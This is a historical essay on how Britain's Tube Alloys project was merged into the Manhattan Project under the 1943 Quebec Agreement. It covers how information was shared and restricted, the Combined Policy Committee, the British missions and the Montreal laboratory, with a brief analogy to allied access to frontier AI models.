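# The Quebec Agreement, the McMahon Act and Britain's exclusion from the atomic partnership

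## Two atomic projects and the first refusal to share, 1940–1943

On 19 August 1943, President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill signed the secret Quebec Agreement, under which Britain merged its atomic bomb project, codenamed Tube Alloys, into the much larger American one, the Manhattan Project. The US Congress cut off cooperation with Britain when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. Britain built its own bomb, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

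The episode is a well-documented case of a general problem: what can the junior partner in a secret project expect once the senior partner no longer needs it? The answer depends on what the junior partner wants. *Access to knowledge* means learning how to make the weapon. *Access to the product* means having the weapon or being able to use it. *A say over use* means a voice in decisions about when and against whom to use it, even when someone else holds it. A partner can have one of these without another. For example, an air force can carry another country's bombs without knowing how to build one, and a government that knows how to build bombs may still have no influence over those its ally holds.

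For a US ally today, the product in question may be a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Full possession would mean holding the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who has them and enough computers can run it. In 1940 the product was an atomic bomb, which was still only a calculation that Britain had done.

### How Britain came to lead

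Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, when a neutron strikes it. The split releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and if enough of those split other nuclei, a chain reaction follows. Uranium-235, the variety (isotope) of uranium that splits most readily, makes up only about 0.7 per cent of the natural metal; nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Separating the two isotopes is hard because they are chemically alike and differ only slightly in weight. In gaseous diffusion, the method British scientists came to favour, pumps push a uranium gas through a porous barrier over and over, and the lighter isotope gets through a little faster each time.

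Plutonium offered a way round this. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor (then called a "pile"), and because it is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium.

At the start of 1940, most physicists who had thought about a uranium bomb assumed that it would need tons of the metal. The French physicist Francis Perrin had put the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, at about 40 tonnes. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, considered pure uranium-235 instead. They were free to do so because, as enemy aliens, they could not work on the university's secret radar project. A larger sphere of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because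 they are produced throughout its volume but escape only through its surface. At the critical mass, production just keeps pace with loss. Frisch and Peierls found that a sphere of pure uranium-235 about 2 centimetres in radius might be enough. They estimated that a bomb would need between 1 and 10 kilograms and would have the power of thousands of tons of TNT.

In *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the historian Andrew Brown calls the Frisch-Peierls memorandum the Magna Carta of the nuclear age and points out that it also contained the first statement of mutual deterrence. Frisch and Peierls feared a German bomb, saw no defence except the threat of a similar weapon, and wanted Britain to start making one even if it never meant to attack with it.

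A committee of senior scientists, code-named MAUD, took up the idea and set four universities to work on it. In July 1941 the committee reported that a uranium bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943. It recognised that the project might be beyond Britain's means and recommended continued collaboration with the United States. Lord Cherwell, an Oxford physicist and Churchill's closest scientific adviser, put the case to him that August. According to the Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons*, Churchill told his Chiefs of Staff that he was "personally quite content with existing explosives" but authorised a full-scale effort. Brown reckons that this made Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb. Sir John Anderson, the Lord President of the Council, became the minister responsible. Wallace Akers of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) became director,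 and his appointment later caused trouble in Washington.

American work was slower than British work, and its purpose was less clear. Britain had offered the United States a general exchange of scientific secrets in July 1940, and John Cockcroft, one of the scientists sent over to carry it out, found the American uranium effort smaller than the British and behind it. Most of the information went from Britain to the United States, and some of it got no further than Washington. When the Birmingham physicist Mark Oliphant flew over in late August 1941 to find out why nobody had responded to the MAUD findings, he learned that Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American Uranium Committee, had locked the papers in a safe. Oliphant then went to see the leading American physicists himself. He told one group that the bomb would cost $25 million (the American estimate sixteen months later was $400 million),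 and that it was up to them to build it because Britain had neither the money nor the manpower.

### The offer of October 1941

Vannevar Bush, director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and James Conant, president of Harvard, ran the scientific side of American war research. According to Brown, when they first learned of the British work, they questioned whether uranium research should continue at all. They moved quickly after receiving the final MAUD report on 3 October 1941. Bush (1942), in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, recalled briefing the president on 9 October about the state of research in both countries.

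Two days after the briefing, Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their efforts or even conduct them jointly. He thought the matter important enough to send the letter by hand, but Churchill did not reply until December. British officials had also left unanswered a similar offer that Bush and Conant made in August. The historian Warren Kimball (2007), in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*, records the December reply as an agreement. It was one in form, since Churchill assured Roosevelt that he was willing to collaborate, but the two programmes stayed separate and their scientists went on exchanging results.

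British officials cited worries about American security as their reason. This was a poor reason, because John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, had already passed the MAUD report to Moscow. Privately, they also worried that the Americans might retreat into isolation after the war, as they had after 1918, and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone. Brown also attributes the refusal to a British feeling that they were ahead in the science and to imperial habits of mind that blinded them to the economics.

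Cherwell had raised another objection with Churchill just before the MAUD report appeared, arguing that whoever owned a plant for separating uranium could dictate terms to everyone else. He wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse" to putting himself "completely at his mercy", so he would not press the Americans to build the plant.

This forecast was very good, but it was less useful as a guide to policy in 1941, since the MAUD scientists had already concluded that full-scale production would have to take place in the United States. It is hard to know whether Britain would have done better by accepting Roosevelt's offer. A joint project would still have depended on American factories, and a 1941 bargain would have rested on the word of the same two leaders. But Britain never again had so much to offer relative to what it was asking for.

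### The positions reverse

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, far more American money became available for the bomb. Britain was spending about £430,000 a year on atomic research and development, and the engineering firm Metropolitan-Vickers was building diffusion units worth £150,000. The Manhattan Project came to spend £8.75 million on research and development, twenty times as much, and to award construction contracts worth £100 million.

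British scientists who visited in 1942 were astonished by the pace of the American project. On 30 July Anderson warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that the country must capitalise on it quickly. He wrote that Britain could now make a real contribution to a merger but would soon have little or nothing to offer. According to Brown, a year after the MAUD report Britain lacked the steel and the skilled men to build even a pilot plant for isotope separation.

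Churchill thought he already had the president's promise. He and Roosevelt had discussed the bomb in June 1942 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's family home in New York State, and Kimball writes that they agreed on unrestricted sharing. They put nothing on paper, which, in Kimball's account, allowed the Americans who ran the project to be ignorant of the policy, or to pretend to be.

The US Army meanwhile took over building the plants, and in September 1942 General Leslie Groves became director of the Manhattan Project. He enforced strict compartmentalisation, so each worker learned only what the job required. In October Bush and Conant persuaded Roosevelt that the United States should develop the bomb independently. On 2 December physicists in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction. British laboratories had contributed a good deal to the research, but the project was becoming a construction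 programme in which Britain had almost no part.

### The rule of December 1942

The argument for restricting Britain survives in some detail. On 14 December 1942 Conant wrote Bush a letter about relations with the British, which Alex Wellerstein (2012) discusses in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*. The next day Bush's Military Policy Committee, which supervised the project, completed its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), now in the National Security Archive. The report repeats whole sentences from Conant's letter, and Bush sent the report to the president within two days.

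The reasoning is that allies presumably have only one reason to give each other secret military information: to help win the war they are both fighting. In most fields this favours sharing, because both countries are making similar weapons. But the British had told the Americans that neither Britain nor Canada had the facilities to build plants for uranium-235 or plutonium, and that they did not intend to manufacture either during the war. Knowing how to build such plants therefore could not help Britain fight, so the United States had no reason to share that knowledge.

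The committee then considered what the American side would lose in a breach. British experience with gaseous diffusion would be helpful, but Washington had already decided not to wait for it. A group was assembling in Canada under Hans von Halban, a refugee physicist from Paris who perhaps knew more than anyone about heavy-water reactors. Losing its help would hurt the American project but not stop it. Canada might also withhold heavy water from a plant at Trail, British Columbia, but that plant would make half a ton a month, and the Americans planned to make at least four times as much themselves by January 1944. The committee hesitated only over uranium ore, because it did not yet know how much Colorado could supply.

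The committee also argued that stopping the exchange would not be unfair to the British. In its view, both countries had the same basic ideas, and so did the enemy. The two diffusion processes had developed separately but with frequent exchange, and nobody could say which country had borrowed more. If either country had a special claim, it was the United States, because plutonium, it said, was "strictly a U.S. invention".

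This accounting was somewhat generous to the American side. Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather had studied plutonium as a possible explosive at Cambridge as part of the MAUD work. More importantly, the committee counted inventions but ignored timing. Without the MAUD report, the American project would have begun months later, and everyone cared most about the date of the first bomb.

The committee set out three options: stop all exchange, share everything including production, or share only what the recipient could use immediately. It recommended the third and explained how to apply it.

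| Subject | What Britain would receive | The committee's ground |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation of uranium | Nothing | Britain was doing no work on it |
| Gaseous diffusion | Unrestricted exchange with the American firms designing and building the plant | Britain had its own process well along in development |
| Plutonium and heavy water | Scientific research, but no plant designs and no access to plants | Neither Britain nor Canada planned to produce |
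| Bomb design | Nothing | The work belonged to a special secret laboratory |

The test of present use put Britain at a disadvantage, though it sounded neutral, because it measured each partner's need by what that partner was already building, and Britain was building very little. Britain was short of labour and supplies, but it also had no plans for a full-scale plant because, as the committee's report put it, the British "now lean on us" for that stage of the work. Britain was therefore kept out of the American project on the ground that it relied on it.

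Roosevelt approved the rule in December, accepting that it might slow his own programme. He knew the British view when he did so. Bush had written in a note added to his covering letter of 16 December, also in the National Security Archive (1942), that Akers had now set out the British position and that the British would undoubtedly object if the exchange did not extend to plants and production. He enclosed a side-by-side summary of the two positions.

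The word "extend" shows how differently the two governments saw the matter. Bush regarded the existing arrangement as only a scientific exchange. In another letter in the National Security Archive, he had told Roosevelt that exchange on the science had been full and that he would "with due caution" give the British a copy of an American report. According to the committee's report, his letters to Anderson on wider questions were "so constructed as not to commit us in any way". In his view the United States was declining to add something new, while Churchill, with the Hyde Park conversation in mind, thought it was taking away something the president had promised. Churchill had no document to prove the promise.

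The restrictions went further than the committee's scheme. American officials stopped sharing information about heavy water production, electromagnetic separation, the physical and chemical properties of plutonium, the details of bomb design, and the reactions of fast neutrons. Several of these subjects are basic science, and the committee had proposed to keep sharing basic science on plutonium. The joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal, which was trying to design a reactor, suffered most. Britain retaliated by no longer sending scientists to the United States, and American work that had relied on them slowed. The Americans then stopped sharing information altogether.

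### Motives on each side

Conant's stated reason for keeping production in American hands was that secrecy would be easier to control among fewer people. Wellerstein thinks events proved him right, since Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging of the wartime atomic spies, later came to the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos with the British delegation. He also thinks Conant misjudged what the British could contribute, because the delegation, including Fuchs, did important work on the bomb.

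Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, argued more simply that the United States was doing "ninety percent of the work" and should, for the present, share no more than it had to. This was an argument about bargaining power. If access depended on contribution, Britain's share would shrink every month as the American plants went up, which Anderson had foreseen in July.

Suspicion of commercial motives lay behind both. Atomic energy promised electricity as well as bombs, and the committee's report said it might begin a new phase in human control over nature. Akers and several of his colleagues came from ICI, and American officials suspected that the company wanted to learn from a vast American investment and build a profitable industry on it after the war. Conant's letter does not mention this, but Wellerstein reports that Conant and Bush both worried about it. Bush told Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's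 closest aide, that information would go to those who needed it and could use it now to further the war, but not to those who wanted it for postwar purposes.

The British also suspected the Americans of commercial motives, and both sides had some evidence for their suspicions. Hopkins told Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, that some American officials expected to return to big business after the war and were eager to keep control of commercial atomic energy. The British historian Robin Edmonds, quoted by Kimball, summed up the quarrel by saying that the Americans thought Britain was trying to profit cheaply from their enterprise, and the British thought the Americans wanted a military and industrial monopoly.

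When British ministers and advisers answered the charge directly, they said that commerce did not interest them. Britain wanted to be sure of having atomic weapons after the war, and Cherwell told the Americans that it saw the bomb mainly as a means of restraining the Soviet Union. The answer was probably sincere, but it was awkward because Bush's rule excluded all postwar purposes, including bombs as well as power stations. Still, Cherwell had replaced a motive the Americans resented with one that a president might find easier to accept.

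### The price of going alone

If the Americans would not share, Britain could in principle build a bomb without them. The Tube Alloys directorate worked out what this would take.

The uranium route needed a gaseous diffusion plant that could produce 1 kilogram of weapons-grade uranium a day. Research and development would cost up to £3 million and construction in wartime Britain up to £50 million, for a total of up to £53 million, more than a hundred times the country's annual spending on atomic research. For the plutonium route, the directorate assumed a reactor producing 1 kilogram a day. The reactor would have to be built in Canada, which would take up to five years and cost £5 million. Heavy water facilities would add £5 million to £10 million and uranium metal production another £1.5 million, for a total of £11.5 million to £16.5 million.

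In December 1942 the American committee thought an efficient bomb would need about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, well above the range Frisch and Peierls had given. A kilogram a day was a reasonable target for a plant because it would yield roughly one bomb a month.

The low British figure for plutonium is somewhat suspect. At the wartime rate of four dollars to the pound, the total comes to between $46 million and $66 million. The Americans expected to pay around $100 million for a plutonium plant of the same output, excluding the uranium supply, and they had a working experimental reactor to learn from. For uranium, the British figure was higher, at about $212 million, against $150 million for the construction of the American diffusion plant. British planners may have known less about reactors. American officials had stopped giving them information on subjects that included the properties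 of plutonium, so the cut-off did the most harm to work on the cheaper route.

Labour, materials and power were a bigger obstacle than money. The directorate estimated that the work would need 20,000 workers, many of them highly skilled, along with 500,000 tons of steel and 500,000 kilowatts of electricity. All of this would have to come out of other war production, and the project would need priority over nearly everything else. Even then, a British bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war in Europe. Ministers would therefore have had to justify spending on that scale in 1943 by Britain's position after the war, while the country was still fighting for survival. The officials who considered the estimate agreed unanimously that Britain should first try again to get American cooperation.

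Churchill took studies of an independent British project to Washington in May 1943, and Kimball describes him as ready to put pressure on Roosevelt. The studies had obvious weaknesses as a threat, since an American who read them closely would have seen that Britain could carry out the plan only by damaging the common war effort, and too late to affect the war. But they did show that Britain was serious about eventually having a bomb, with or without help.

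### May to July 1943

At the Casablanca conference in January 1943, Churchill spoke to Hopkins about the American refusal to share atomic information, and came away believing that the president would put it right when he returned home. On 16 February, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, Churchill (1943) asked for news and complained that the American War Department wanted reports of British experiments while "refusing altogether any information about theirs".

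The Office of the Historian's *List of papers* summarizes each of the messages that followed in one line. Hopkins asked on 24 February for precise information about the misunderstanding. Three days later Churchill sent him a request for renewed cooperation and a memorandum on the history of the dispute. Churchill asked again on 20 March, and Hopkins assured him that a reply would come soon. In mid-April Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, was still asking, through the ambassador, about the American answer.

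The Americans were softening their position for their own reasons. By March Bush and Conant had concluded that British help would benefit parts of the project. They wanted James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, and Peierls to discuss bomb design with Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work at Los Alamos. Kellogg, the company building the diffusion plant, wanted British comments on its design. These requests meant that Britain could trade the skills of particular people, which did not depend on steel or electricity.

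On the afternoon of 25 May, during the Washington conference, Cherwell and Bush argued about the exchange of information in Hopkins's office at the White House while Hopkins looked on. Cherwell explained that Britain's postwar interest was in weapons. At the same conference, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed that the project should be a joint one and that the exchange should resume. Accounts differ on how much Roosevelt knew when he agreed. In some, Hopkins reported to him after the meeting. The State Department's editors, in a note to Bush's memorandum of the *Hopkins–Bush–Cherwell meeting, 3:30 p.m.* (1943), write that Roosevelt apparently first learned the substance of the discussion from Bush on 24 June. If they are right, Roosevelt agreed to share information before he had heard why Britain wanted it.

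Hopkins confirmed the commitment to Churchill by telegram on 17 June. A week later Bush saw the president and told him what Cherwell had said about a British bomb. According to Kimball, Bush took Roosevelt's nods and mild remarks to mean that he found Cherwell's attitude "astounding". Kimball doubts that Bush read him correctly, and cites Eleanor Roosevelt's warning that visitors often wrongly believed her husband had agreed with them. Roosevelt did not tell Bush about his promise to Churchill, so Bush left with no reason to change anything and American policy stayed the same.

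Churchill pressed again on 9 July. Hopkins now told Roosevelt that the president had made Churchill a firm commitment and could only "go through with it". On 20 July Roosevelt sent Bush a written order to resume full exchange with the British "in an inclusive manner". But Bush was in London on other business, and the order did not reach him for ten days.

The people who met to settle the terms did not know that the president had already decided. In London, Churchill had angrily told Bush that American bureaucrats were obstructing an agreement on which Roosevelt had given his word of honour. Bush suggested that he raise it with Stimson, who was also in the city. On 22 July, Bush and Stimson met Churchill, Cherwell and Anderson at 10 Downing Street. Stimson had just argued repeatedly with the British over the invasion of France and did not want to seem to oppose them on everything. He was also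 more sensitive than Bush to the suggestion that the United States was treating Britain unfairly. Churchill said he had no interest in commercial atomic energy, and Bush proposed a five-point plan, which Stimson promised to put to the president.

Churchill may have made concessions here for something Roosevelt had granted two days earlier. But the president's spoken assurances in June 1942 and May 1943 had not changed what Bush, Conant and Groves did, so a written text was worth some concessions. News of Roosevelt's decision reached London on 27 July, and Anderson left for Washington with a draft. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which the two leaders signed on 19 August, gave several reasons for pooling their work, including that building large plants twice would be "an improvident use of war resources".

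## What the Quebec Agreement promised about information, and what was shared

The agreement filled four typed pages of notepaper from the Citadelle in Quebec, where Roosevelt and Churchill mostly discussed the invasion of France. Anderson had written a first draft in London, and Churchill had reworded it in grander language. Anderson reached Washington on 5 August and went through the draft with Bush and Conant. By 11 August they had a text to recommend to both leaders.

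The Quebec Agreement has five articles. In the first three, the two governments promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without each other's consent. Article four concerns commerce after the war. Article five covers the exchange of information and sets up a committee to oversee it.

In the preamble to the *Quebec Agreement*, the two leaders wrote that finishing the project quickly was vital to "our common safety in the present War", and they thought they would finish sooner by pooling "all available British and American brains and resources". Because building large plants in both countries would be wasteful, "a far greater expense has fallen upon the United States". Article four calls this arrangement "a wise division of war effort".

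That was a generous description of Britain's position. Bush's committee had treated the lack of British plants as a reason to withhold information, but the president had now signed a text that presented it as Britain's side of a joint plan. The wording proved useful in 1946, when Churchill's successor, Clement Attlee, argued that Britain had earned American help by voluntarily giving up its own work. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, records this argument.

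### Three levels of exchange

Article five set different rules for different people and subjects. Members of a new Combined Policy Committee and their "immediate technical advisers" would exchange all information on every part of the project. In scientific research and development there would be "full and effective interchange of information and ideas", but only between people in the two countries "engaged in the same sections of the field". Information on the design, construction and operation of large plants would pass only under "ad hoc arrangements", made separately for each part of the field where they seemed necessary or desirable to finish the project as early as possible. The committee had to approve each one.

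Complete exchange therefore applied to only a handful of people. A minister or field marshal on the committee could learn that a plant was behind schedule, but would understand little from drawings of its pumps. The technical advisers could understand more of what they saw, but nothing in the agreement entitled them to share it with colleagues at home.

The rule for research resembled the test Bush's committee had applied in December 1942, when Britain was to receive only what it could use at once. A British laboratory that did no work on a subject still had no claim to American results on it. But Britain could now meet the condition by sending scientists to join American teams, because they would then be engaged in the same section of the field as their American colleagues.

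Information about plants was to be shared only if it might help produce the bomb sooner. An American company could easily justify seeking British advice on its own plant on those grounds, but British engineers could not justify seeing a plant so that they could build one after the war. They might still learn from the designs they reviewed, but they would see only those on which the Americans wanted comments.

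The agreement the president signed at Quebec promised a good deal less than full cooperation. Wellerstein writes that by mid-1943 Churchill had convinced Roosevelt that full cooperation was the only true path, which may be a fair account of Roosevelt's attitude.

### The price in article four

In article four the British government accepted that the US president would set the terms for sharing "any post-war advantages of an industrial or commercial character". Churchill also disclaimed any interest in these advantages beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world".

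Article four made the president the only judge of what was fair, so the requirement of fairness did little to limit him. If Britain had wanted to sell electricity from reactors in 1950, and the president had thought this unfair to American companies, Britain could have protested, but nothing in the article would have entitled it to go ahead.

Article four did not mention weapons, which were Britain's real postwar interest, as Cherwell had explained in May. Churchill was therefore giving up what he cared about least to calm the suspicion that had harmed him most in Washington. However, a reactor that makes plutonium for bombs also makes heat that can drive a power station, and the agreement contains no rule for deciding which kind of "advantage" such a reactor would be.

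The offer seems to have come from Churchill. Bush (1944), in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, recalled that he and Anderson had worked from a memorandum by Churchill that mixed arrangements for wartime exchange with political and postwar points. Bush recommended the wartime arrangements to Roosevelt but expressly declined to advise on the political and postwar points, assuming the president would ask someone else. He believed Stimson had seen the president about some of these points before the conference, but he did not know whom else Roosevelt had consulted. He had the feeling that the president had signed the postwar clauses "without full advice".

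The concession may have harmed Britain's commercial interests less than it appeared to. Arneson describes letters, discussed after the war, in which the president would have declared it just and fair to place no restrictions on Britain's industrial use of atomic energy. The talks broke down in 1946 over other questions, but American officials had been willing to discuss giving up the commercial veto within about three years of getting it.

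### What the text left out

The word "fruition" occurs three times in the agreement, and much came to depend on its meaning, but nobody defined it. The preamble refers to bringing the project to fruition, article five opens with collaboration "in bringing the project to fruition", and the rule on plants allows exchange where the project needs it to reach fruition early.

If fruition meant a working bomb in time for the war, the duty to exchange information ended once the bomb had worked. Arneson took this view and called the wartime bomb the agreement's "sole object". The preamble supports him, because the safety it mentions is safety in the present war. On this reading, British scientists who helped build the bomb in America were bringing forward the end of their country's claim to American information.

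A British reader could, however, conclude that the agreement ran until both governments agreed to end it. In wartime documents "Tube Alloys" could mean atomic energy in general, and a project of that kind would not be complete when the first bomb went off. The UK Parliament's treaty record, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration*, gives 19 August 1943 as the date of both signature and entry into force. The agreement itself contains no expiry date, notice period or procedure for one side to withdraw.

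Even if the Quebec Agreement remained in force after the war, it was of limited use to Britain because it stated no duty to share information in that period. Only article four expressly mentions the postwar period, and in it Britain made the concession.

Britain also could not take a dispute to anyone outside the partnership. The Combined Policy Committee had the power to settle questions about the "interpretation or application" of the agreement, but its members were ministers, officials and officers of the governments that would be in dispute. The committee also worked "subject to the control of the respective Governments", so a government that disliked a ruling could overrule its own members. This arrangement worked tolerably while both governments wanted the same bomb by the same date, but it was little help in 1946, when they disagreed about what "full and effective" cooperation meant.

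### The Combined Policy Committee

The United States had three of the committee's six seats, held by Stimson, Bush and Conant. Britain had two, held by Field Marshal Sir John Dill, its senior officer in Washington, and Colonel J. J. Llewellin, a member of Parliament. Canada had one, held by C. D. Howe, its Minister of Munitions and Supply. The agreement contains no voting rule, and a vote in which Canada sided with Britain would have been tied.

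Canada did not sign the agreement, but it joined the committee that would allocate scarce materials under it. According to letters catalogued by the Churchill Archives Centre, Churchill wrote to the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, on 11 August to propose a Canadian member and suggested Howe. On the day of the signing he sent King a copy of the finished articles for his "most secret information".

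The committee was supposed to agree the programme of work in both countries, keep every part of the project "under constant review", and allocate scarce materials, apparatus and plant. It met eight times in two years. Stimson learned that he was its chairman only on the morning of the first meeting, 8 September 1943.

Much of the regular business went instead to a Technical Subcommittee, which the main committee created that day. Major General Wilhelm Styer chaired it, and the other members were Groves's scientific adviser Richard Tolman, C. J. Mackenzie of Canada's National Research Council, and one British member. The subcommittee could act without consulting the main committee whenever it was unanimous, so any member could force a question up to the main committee by disagreeing. The Americans would not accept Akers as the British member because of his background at ICI. Llewellin nominated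 Chadwick, whom he also wanted to head the whole British mission.

Chadwick suited the Americans much better. He gave up any hope of a British project during the war and, with Churchill's backing, tried to ensure that every request from Groves for help was met. He may have judged that access would depend more on Groves's goodwill than on article five, and if so, the record of the committee's meetings supports that judgment. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, from 1945, list Groves as one of two joint secretaries, alongside Roger Makins of the British embassy.

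### From signature to working rules

Akers expected the exchange to start at once. Before the two leaders signed, he cabled London to send Chadwick, Peierls, Oliphant and Francis Simon, who led the work on gaseous diffusion at Oxford. They landed on 19 August, the day of the signing, and found they could not talk to anyone. American officials did not learn what was in the agreement for another two weeks. On 23 August Bush was still asking the president for instructions, in a memorandum reproduced in *America at war!*, an online thread of wartime documents. Bush told Akers that the visit was premature because the committee first had to set the rules for employing British scientists, and the four men went home.

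In his memorandum, Bush expected the committee to set security rules and "arrange conferences between scientific groups as needed". Under this arrangement, British scientists would have visited for discussions and then left.

Negotiations over the rules went on until December. The rules took effect on the 14th, and by then some British scientists had already started work in the United States. Both the Combined Policy Committee and the Military Policy Committee had to approve the rules first. The Military Policy Committee was an American body that had recommended restricting Britain a year earlier. Its approval gave it a say in how the joint agreement would work, a role that article five does not mention.

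The agreement's wording was loose enough for Groves to keep his system of compartments. The rule for research even suited him, since a compartment was more or less a group of people engaged in the same section of the field. A British scientist who joined one learned what its American members learned and, like them, was kept out of the rest. This was fairer than the restrictions of early 1943, but it affected the two countries differently. The United States owned all the compartments and could combine the information from them after the war, while Britain would have only what its own people had seen.

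### The British missions

The British worked mainly in three places. In New York, a mission under Akers helped to develop the gaseous diffusion process. At the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, Oliphant acted as deputy director and led a team working on electromagnetic separation. In this method, a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter isotope follows a slightly tighter curve, so the two isotopes can be collected separately. At Los Alamos, Chadwick and later Peierls led a group that worked on the bomb itself.

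Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, a study of the British contribution, estimates that the whole British contingent barely exceeded double digits, when Oak Ridge in Tennessee employed close to 75,000 workers and the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, almost 51,000. The group at Los Alamos never had more than about 30 scientists. Anderson and Cherwell had difficulty freeing even this many people, because nearly all of them were already engaged in other war work.

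Six members of the British mission led research groups at Los Alamos, nearly a third of its long-term members by Lee's count. Frisch ran a dangerous experiment that helped establish exactly how much enriched uranium the uranium bomb needed. According to Lee, this made it unnecessary to test that bomb before using it. Geoffrey Taylor's work on explosions helped the laboratory understand implosion, in which explosives squeeze the bomb's core until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction. William Penney, an expert on blast waves, was the only Briton on the committee that drew up the list of Japanese targets.

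How much this mattered to the outcome has been disputed ever since. The American official history called the British contribution "in no sense vital" and its technical and engineering side "practically nil". Groves, who had no wish to share credit, nevertheless called the British research at Los Alamos "substantial" and thanked the mission for its "great contributions". Lee concludes that the United States would have beaten Germany to the bomb without any British help, but that the mission had far more influence than its size would suggest. This seems reasonable, and it means that what Britain had to trade in 1944 was useful to the Americans but not essential.

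In return, Britain gained people who had helped to design an atomic bomb. This served Britain much better than Bush's conferences would have, because a group leader has to know what has gone wrong and what others have tried, while a visitor learns only what the hosts decide to present. Britain drew heavily on this experience for its own bomb after the war, but serious gaps remained in its knowledge, including the metallurgy of plutonium.

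### The Montreal laboratory

The joint laboratory in Montreal shows how article five worked when British scientists stayed outside the American teams. Its staff wanted to build a heavy-water reactor fuelled with natural uranium. Britain and Canada would pay, but they needed heavy water from the Americans and information from the American reactors at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Hanford.

Chadwick argued for a heavy-water reactor at the Combined Policy Committee on 17 February 1944. Conant was unenthusiastic because the reactor was unlikely to affect the war. Groves was more willing, since heavy-water reactors interested American scientists too. On 12 April the Canadian cabinet's war committee approved up to $4 million in capital and $750,000 in operating costs, according to Toronto Metropolitan University, and the Combined Policy Committee agreed the next day that design and construction should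 go ahead.

Groves attached conditions about staff. The Nuclear Museum records that he insisted that Halban and the other scientists who were not British subjects leave, and that Cockcroft become director. The laboratory lost its leading expert as a result. The agreement gave Groves no right to choose the staff of a British and Canadian laboratory, but he could do so because the laboratory needed his heavy water and data.

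He also attached conditions about information. Montreal would receive data from the research reactors at Argonne, near Chicago, and from the X-10 graphite reactor at Oak Ridge, but not from the production reactors at Hanford. It would also receive nothing on plutonium chemistry or on how to separate plutonium from other elements.

According to the Nuclear Museum, however, the April decision provided for full exchange on the reactor's design and on the extraction of its plutonium. Perhaps the committee intended this and Groves's conditions later narrowed it. The restrictions probably better reflect what Montreal received, because the committee formally approved them on 19 September 1944.

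The settlement's terms on reactor data fit article five's rule for research. Scientists at Montreal and Argonne were working on the same problem, so they were entitled to each other's results. Hanford was a large plant, so article five allowed information about its design and operation to be shared only if that would help finish the project at the earliest moment. Sharing it for a Canadian reactor that nobody expected to be finished in time could not meet this test.

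Plutonium chemistry is the difficult case. Studying how a new element behaves is scientific research, and even Bush's committee had proposed in December 1942 to share the science of plutonium with Britain. The Montreal laboratory could therefore have claimed it under the rule for research. One way to resist the claim was to treat the separation of plutonium as part of running a plant, which moved it under the stricter rule. The other, as circular as the December 1942 test, was to point out that the Montreal chemists were not yet engaged in that section of the field.

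Whichever argument lay behind the decision, Britain had no one to appeal to, because the committee that had just approved the restrictions also had the power to interpret article five. The committee included British members, who may well have thought a reactor with restrictions was better than no reactor. On the same day, at Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note promising full collaboration on atomic energy after the defeat of Japan.

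The laboratory moved its work to Chalk River, Ontario, in 1944. Its first reactor, a small experimental one called ZEEP, sustained a chain reaction on 5 September 1945. Japan had surrendered three weeks before, so Conant had been right about the timing. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the Manhattan Project* notes that ZEEP was the first reactor to operate outside the United States and could produce plutonium.

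### Patents

Patents were a separate question, because scientists from three countries were inventing things in one another's laboratories, and each invention might be worth money after the war. Britain and the United States had failed to reach an agreement on patents in 1942, and Britain and Canada had failed in 1943. After the Quebec Agreement, British and American experts tried again, and the Combined Policy Committee endorsed their scheme in September 1944.

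The scheme divided patent rights by territory. Each of the three countries would transfer to the others any rights it held in their countries, and all three would waive claims for compensation. Britain would hand over its American rights in a British invention and receive the British rights in an American one. The scheme applied from the date of the Quebec Agreement. Secrecy delayed the final version until 1956. It covered all patents held in November 1955.

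The partners settled this commercial question on equal terms, without leaving it to the president's sense of fairness. But the settlement was of limited value to Britain, because a patent right lets its owner use an invention without paying for it or being sued, but if the details are secret, someone still has to explain how it works.

### Whether Churchill could have done better

Churchill considered the agreement the best he could get. On this view, Britain accepted the limits on exchange and the surrender in article four in return for technical knowledge it would need for its own weapons after the war. A less flattering view is that he got very little in return. After Bush and Conant had revised Anderson's draft, nothing in it contradicted their existing policy on exchange. Anderson's one important gain was the Combined Policy Committee, but even this helped Conant, who had objected to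 Anderson's proposals for exchange, because the question was left for the committee to settle later.

Both sides worried about looking like the loser. When Conant first heard of the agreement, he said he would feel more at home on the staff of the *Chicago Tribune*, which was known for its hostility to Britain. Anderson feared that Groves would tell Stimson and Bush they had fallen for British "hypocritical cunning".

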